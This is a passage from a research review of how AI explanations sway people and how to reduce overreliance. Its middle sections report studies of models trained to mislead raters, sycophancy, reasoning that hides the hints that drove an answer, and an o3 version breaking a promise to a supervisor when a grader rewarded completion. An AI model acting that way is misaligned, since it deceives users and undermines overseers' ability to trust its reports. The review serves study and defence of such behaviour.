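In the table, "supported" means the available studies mostly agree that the feature makes explanations more convincing, and "mixed" means the results conflict or depend on the setting. The last column shows whether the feature also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

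| Feature | Makes explanations more convincing? | Evidence | Tracks correctness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and statistics in the text | Supported | Ratings | Untested; a model can supply them for wrong answers |
| Links that people can open | Mixed: more acceptance of right answers, less of wrong ones | Behaviour | Yes, if the sources are sound |
| Form of reasoning | Mixed: depends on the subject | Mostly ratings | Untested for most forms |
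| Freedom from contradictions | Supported, but not randomised | Behaviour | Partly; most explanations of wrong answers were consistent too |
| Neutral tone | Mixed: better on average, but not in the ranking of combinations | Ratings | Untested |
| Greater length | Supported | Ratings | No |
| Expressed confidence | Supported | Ratings | Only if it matches how likely the model is to be right |
| Technical language | Mixed for irrelevant neuroscience; untested in AI explanations | Ratings | No, when the detail is irrelevant |
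| Narrative form | Untested against plain sentences | Ratings and hypothetical decisions | Untested |
| Visual emphasis | Mixed: little effect outside mathematics and logic | Ratings | Untested |

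## How training can make models more convincing without making them more correct

In the experiments, length and confident wording both raised people's trust whether or not the answer was right. Training a model on people's ratings can strengthen such features. The best-known method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or choose the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those judgements, because asking a person about every answer would cost too much. Finally, the first model writes many answers, and the training program adjusts it to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely.

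Developers want correct answers, but the training program has only predicted ratings to work from. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, point out that raters have limited time, so they rely on shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. A reward model trained to imitate them has the same weaknesses. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the model aiming to deceive.

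In the invented example below, raters can check 20% of the answers, and they approve those only if they are right. They judge the other 80% by how they sound, approving 90% of the convincing answers and 40% of the hesitant ones. The reward is the average approval rate.

| Answer | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right and convincing | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Wrong and convincing | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
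| Right and hesitant | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Wrong and hesitant | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |

The convincing wrong answer earns more than the hesitant right one because sounding convincing adds 0.4 to the reward, while being right adds only 0.2. This order would reverse only if raters could check more than a third of the answers. When a question is too hard for the model to answer correctly, a more convincing style may be the only way for training to increase the reward.

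### Raters who prefer agreement

One shortcut in judging answers is to approve of those that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied *sycophancy*, in which a model matches a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth, and found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, when a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

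To test whether human ratings encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, and a statistical model used these to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors, but people also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

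The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user with replies that corrected the mistake. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a convincing reply that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

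Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters had not expressed the misconceptions, so flattery alone does not explain why they sometimes preferred the false replies. The test was severe, though, because each false reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the raters could not look anything up.

Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that using its reward model to pick the best of several answers reduced other forms. Sycophancy was also present before the reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training probably contributed to it.

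Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied the same question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three sets of human ratings. The first, HH-RLHF, is the set that Sharma and colleagues had analysed. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers and how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Ratings | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference |
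|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Raters often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. When users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which collected ratings in five countries to study differences in values. These results weaken the claim that human raters generally teach models to flatter. Whether they do seems to depend on who rates the answers and what developers ask them to judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model could still learn a general habit of agreeing from ratings that mostly reward deserved agreement.

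### Judging answers against the clock

A model can also win approval in ways other than agreeing with the user. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF, to test whether the training made its wrong answers more convincing in general.

In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. People then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote a short program, and people had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests. The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language, and they earned more for correct judgements.

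The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, they used an automatic reward that imitated a hurried human tester by giving credit to any program that passed the two simplest tests.

| Training | Change in approval | Wrong answers judged right, before | Wrong answers judged right, after |
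|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they do not reflect a change in which questions it could answer. The judges put in at least as much effort with the trained models, using the full three minutes for the passages either way and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

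Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, this kind of contradiction made people more suspicious. After training, the model argued more consistently and invented more believable evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the judges thought of.

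The main objection comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to about a tenth of their average length during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the model being trained could rarely find the right answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all and could check almost nothing.

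Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Chatbot Arena ratings, but used a newer model, had it reason before answering and gave both models the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again, the model learned little, though its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. They did not rerun the other two kinds of training or repeat the tests with people. They also found that the code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

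Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were deliberate, since real raters also work with limited information. This is true of some rating work, but they had presented the training as standard in their paper and had not mentioned these limits. The human judgements still show that a model trained this way can fool people who have the evidence in front of them. These judgements are much weaker evidence that ordinary training has the same effect, especially when the model could earn a higher reward by finding the right answer.

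### Reasons that leave out what drove the answer

Training can also produce convincing text that omits the real basis of an answer. Many models now write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning is faithful to how the model reached its answer by adding a hint to the question, such as a note that a professor favours option C. If the model changes its answer to C, the hint has influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

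In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that hints changed models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its solution would have looked ordinary to a reader, but an analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because this led to 4.

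Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, extended the tests to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so length did not indicate honesty. Training that rewarded correct answers made models mention hints more often at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

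Young then gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models whose weights are public. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged 39.7% to 89.9% of the hints that influenced the answer. This share varied more with the model's family and training method than with its size. A simpler keyword search found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only about 28.6% of the final answers did, so someone who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn what influenced it. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, but final answers may also omit it because they are summaries.

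Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that reasoning can be faithful but incomplete. Reasoning that left out a hint given to the model often still appeared to contribute to the answer in other tests, such as replacing the reasoning with dots to see whether the answer changed. They also had models answer the same question many times. When the hint was attributed to a professor, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, though two others stayed below 50%. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting.

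Whether the model's explanation is unfaithful or only incomplete matters for judging the model, but it matters less for someone deciding whether to accept the answer. If the professor's opinion decided the answer, a list of scientific reasons will make the answer seem better supported than it is either way.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research that found unfaithful reasoning even without artificial hints. For example, a model might argue that X is greater than Y when asked one way, and that Y is greater than X when asked the other way. Reasoning seems more dependable when a model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work that supports this, and other work showing that models may keep writing reasons long after their answer is settled.

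### Automated graders

Besides human ratings, developers use scores from other language models and from programs that check whether code passes its tests. These automated graders can have their own weaknesses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language model whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values shifted the results in both directions.

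Training may also teach a model to respond to what the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

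| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what the grader supposedly wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, on average across 14 sets of tasks. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the training run.

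A model like this could give correct answers when it predicts that a grader will check them and merely convincing ones when it does not. Højmark and colleagues make a similar argument about flawed graders, but they did not test explanations or ask people to judge anything. Their experiment covered one training run and mostly short coding tasks.

There is even less evidence about products in everyday use. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of unspoken awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This finding does not show that the model misled the grader. Chandna and colleagues criticize the experiment by Wen and colleagues but accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They write that this has already happened in production systems, though with feedback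 from users, not hired raters. Measuring the effect would require people to judge a commercial model's answers from before and after each stage of its training, which none of these studies did.

### Rewarding solutions that are easy to check

Rewarding only correct answers would remove the incentive to fool raters, but it can make the reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on primary-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

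Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models together. A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A much larger *prover* wrote solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role, assigned at random. It earned a reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong solutions in the sneaky role. The verifier then learned from the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, before the next round began.

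The helpful solutions became more accurate over the rounds, and people judged them faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, they were as easy to judge as the original model's solutions and were correct much more often. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness, and the researchers call this loss of accuracy a *legibility tax*. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although this part of the study had flaws in its design.

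In another test, the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier. The prover's accuracy fell below 20% against some verifiers. This is the simplest version of the problem with training models on human approval. Larger verifiers and those from later training rounds were harder to fool. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, and training with a very small verifier was unstable.

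The method needs problems with known answers, because the program cannot reward either role without a record of which solutions are correct. It is therefore unsuitable for tasks such as screening health proposals. Even where the answers are known, as with photographs of moles, a well-trained verifier might accept an explanation that mentions only features a layperson cannot assess.

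## Tests of ways to reduce the harm

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make errors easier to find by changing how a model learned to write. Other researchers leave the model unchanged and vary the explanation, when people see it, or the information shown with it. Such a change can reduce overreliance just by making people distrust every answer, so it also matters whether people still accept right answers.

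### Making answers cheaper to check

People may accept wrong answers because checking them seems not to be worth the trouble. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe this as a choice between two strategies. A person can engage with the task, by solving it alone or by checking the AI's answer, or can simply rely on the AI. Relying takes almost no effort but lets errors through. In simplified form, checking pays if

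chance that the AI is wrong × value of avoiding an error > effort of checking.

An explanation can make people more likely to check an AI's answer by reducing the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations in earlier experiments often didn't reduce it, because following an argument about a reading passage takes about as much work as answering the question alone. The formula also implies that people will check less as an AI becomes more accurate, since they are less likely to find an error.

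The researchers tested the account by showing people mazes and asking which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the error without solving the maze.

In an experiment with 340 people, drawing the AI's route through the maze made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in large ones of 50 by 50 squares. Small mazes are easy to solve unaided, so the route saved people little work. When the researchers gave the route in words instead ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than when people saw only the AI's prediction. In an exploratory follow-up, the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people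 who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

In another experiment, 114 people earned a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each large maze they got right. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was larger. If an AI gets one maze in five wrong, catching every error earns an average of 0.2 cents more per maze with the small bonus and 10 cents more with the large one.

Vasconcelos and colleagues do not report separately how often people accepted right answers. But the drawn route also raised overall accuracy in the large mazes, whereas general distrust would probably have lowered it, because most of the AI's answers were right. However, mazes suit this remedy unusually well, because every wrong explanation contained a visible flaw and everyone knows that a route can't cross a wall.

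Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. They compare the maze with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions seem to take very long to find but are quick to check.

Two explanations can take the same form even though only one lets the reader check the answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, reading that sentence is enough to confirm the answer. But if an AI labels a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, the highlighting looks sensible but isn't enough to confirm the label, because the review ends by calling the film terrible.

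A small change to the question can also remove the benefit. If the question is which of a maze's three exits is nearest, a valid route to one does not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier research. In the five where they judge that the explanation allowed verification, people with AI help did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's predictions and confidence scores. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help when they let people verify the AI's answer, but they classified the explanations themselves, after the results were public. Their argument also implies that better explanations can do only so much when a prediction can't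 yet be verified. For example, nothing in a defendant's file can confirm today that the person will reoffend.

### Reasons for and against

If an AI can argue for any answer, a designer could show people arguments for both sides. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool others. For each claim, ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, read ten retrieved passages and gave a verdict with a short explanation. Its verdicts were right 78% of the time.

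One group of 16 people saw these explanations. Another group saw two texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The table shows how often people's answers matched ChatGPT's verdict, including in groups that did not see the verdict. The d′ values are approximate.

| What people saw | Matched right verdicts | Matched wrong verdicts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
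| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Reasons for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

People who read a wrong explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who saw the same claims alone. Many of those who read the wrong explanations said that they looked convincing, especially when they quoted the passages, or that they themselves knew nothing about the topic and had trusted ChatGPT.

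Showing people reasons for both sides reduced their agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 points, but also reduced their agreement with right ones by 14. Both changes were statistically significant. The d′ values are almost the same, which suggests that people mostly became less willing to agree. But the gap between the two agreement rates widened from 22 points to 29, so people may have become modestly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Overall accuracy probably fell, because right verdicts were much more common than wrong ones. Weighting the rates by ChatGPT's accuracy gives an overall accuracy of about 76% with the ordinary explanation and 69% with both sides.

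Showing readers reasons for and against a claim fails when the model argues the wrong side well. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for games won. ChatGPT argued for the claim by repeating that he was third, and against it by saying that he was fifth. A reader who did not know the rankings could not tell from the two texts which was right.

In other cases, the weaker argument contained an obvious mistake. When asked to refute the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons, ChatGPT wrote that the planet's 14 moons contradicted it. Readers of ordinary explanations also relied on such mistakes, and about 41% of their comments on errors they had caught mentioned a contradiction. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, so readers would lose one of their best clues.

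When ChatGPT was wrong, people shown the Wikipedia passages did about as well as people shown the two-sided reasons. When it was right, they did somewhat better, though the groups were too small for either difference to be clear. People took an average of 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with an explanation. They did not do significantly better with both the passages and the explanation than with the passages alone.

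### Making people think before they accept

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Hospitals use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who looked at photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them with figures for carbohydrates and flavour.

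In one version, people had to click a button to see the advice. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it. In the third, they gave their own answer first, as some participants did in the skin study. The comparison groups saw the advice and explanation immediately, and some also saw a confidence score when the AI was unsure.

When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time in the comparison groups and 48% of the time with a forcing step. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27%. People without AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so even with forcing, wrong advice left people worse off than no advice. For the whole decision, including the replacement, acceptance of wrong advice fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance.

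Buçinca and colleagues do not report results for right advice separately, but their averages give a rough estimate. People identified the right ingredient in 56% of all cases without forcing and 57% with it. Since forcing helped them when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right, with success falling from about 72% to 67%. The forcing steps therefore seem to have done more than make people trust the AI less in general, at least for this part of the task, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out.

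People rated the systems with forcing steps as more complex. They also trusted and liked these systems slightly less, but the difference was not significant across the whole group. It was significant among people with a high *need for cognition*, who enjoy effortful thinking. These people also benefited most, accepting 57% of the wrong ingredient choices with forcing, compared with 77% without it. Among people with a lower need for cognition, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. A company that chose its design by customer satisfaction might drop the forcing steps because of complaints from the users who benefited most from them.

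### Warnings and signs of doubt

Forcing steps slow everyone down, but a warning takes almost no effort to add. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to advice written by GPT-4o. One added a line that began "Remember to verify this information". Another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. The third removed the final answer and left only the reasoning, so people had to work out what the AI was recommending.

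About 400 people answered two law-school admission questions and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw AI advice that could be good or bad. The table gives the results for the law-school questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

| Version of the advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
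|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a warning | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and removing the answer both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced acceptance of right advice, although those changes could be due to chance. Only the warning reduced acceptance of wrong advice while increasing acceptance of right advice, and the ratio between the two rates improved significantly (p = 0.04).

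This is surprising because the same warning appeared under good and bad advice, so people could not use it to tell them apart. It could have helped only by prompting people to check the advice, which they could do using the information in the law-school questions. But the result is fragile because it rests on two questions and is one of many comparisons. The warning also did not significantly improve the balance between right and wrong advice in the jar task, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer.

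Highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertain wording rather than uncertain facts. A model can give similar probabilities to two words that mean the same thing, or a high probability to every word in a false sentence. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In the jar task, removing the answer made people ignore both good and bad estimates, perhaps because they did not want to do the last calculation themselves.

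### Putting the evidence within reach

In the study by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people reject wrong answers, but most participants never opened one. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence on the page, one click away. They asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims taken from fact-checking websites. For each claim, people could use the AI's verdict or say that more research was needed. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based its verdict on.

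The researchers varied only the explanation. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read what had made the AI more or less certain, and a third saw just the verdict and a certainty score.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |

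The groups did not differ significantly, and d′ was close to 1 in all three. About two-thirds of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants named the evidence as a basis for 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

People read less when they were given explanations. Without explanations, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with them. Some readers apparently treated the explanation as a summary. That saved them work without a clear increase in accepted errors, but it could be dangerous if the explanation left out the one passage that contradicted the verdict.

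The experiment can't show how much the evidence helped, because every group had it. Participants could also doubt a verdict easily, because they only had to choose between accepting it and asking for more research, not find the right answer. Warren and colleagues had introduced this choice because in early trials people read the evidence and ignored the AI. The evidence could also mislead people. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability.

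The study's results still agree with those of the experiments with Wikipedia passages and with the evidence-only assistant described earlier. In these fact-checking tasks, people who could read the evidence were only a little more accurate when they also saw the AI's argument about it. However, most of the claims were about matters an ordinary reader could follow. Reading two dermatology papers may not help a patient judge a diagnosis.

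### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design *high-risk* systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

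These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). It did not defer the transparency duties for AI systems that interact directly with people, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Those duties cover telling people that they are dealing with an AI, but not explaining its answers.

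Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of a decision if an organisation based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and it has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. Cuatrecasas does not list this article among the postponed sections, but it does list the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

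An explanation that persuades people without helping them find errors could probably satisfy Article 86. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and truthfully writes that a credit model scored the applicant poorly because they had only been in their current job a short time, and that a loan officer confirmed the decision. The letter covers the AI's role and the main reason. It could also convince the applicant that the refusal was sound, even if the model gives far too much weight to recent job changes. The article does not require the bank to test whether its explanations make readers better at spotting bad decisions.

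An invented reason would be easier to challenge, because it would misstate the main elements of the decision. Much depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes faithfulness and plausibility from *utility*, or whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. A fluent letter can be plausible but not help someone decide whether to appeal.

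Article 14 offers a stronger basis for objecting to such explanations. If a bank's loan officers accept more wrong scores when they see an explanation, and are no better at telling wrong scores from right ones, the bank will struggle to show that they oversee the system effectively. But to discover this, someone would have to measure how often the officers accept wrong scores and how often they accept right ones. Training staff to be aware of automation bias is much easier to document, but it may affect their decisions no more than a standard warning would.

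### Contesting, auditing and learning

Fok and Weld limit their criticism to explanations that help someone decide a single case with AI advice. In other uses of explanations, people may have more time to check them or more to check them against.

Someone who contests a decision often knows things about their own life that the decision-maker does not. If a bank tells an applicant that the model counted debts of £20,000, the applicant can easily check this against a bank statement and show that the real figure is £2,000. The explanation must also be faithful to how the model reached its decision. If the model ignored the debts and refused the loan for another reason, correcting the figure won't change the outcome. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability when someone makes one isolated decision, but an appeal may depend on faithfulness.

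Auditors and developers examine a whole system rather than one answer, so they can search hundreds of explanations for a pattern. For example, a lung-cancer program may keep marking something outside the lung, or a horse classifier may keep marking a copyright tag. But they cannot rely on explanations alone, because explanations can leave out what a model uses, as the rules in the bail study left out race.

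Explanations may also help people learn from an AI that does a task better than they do. A radiologist might discover a sign of disease that the AI uses and look for it in later scans. Unlike someone making a single decision, learners can test what they have learned on new cases with known outcomes. Without that feedback, they may draw false conclusions from correct answers, as some people apparently did in the building experiment.
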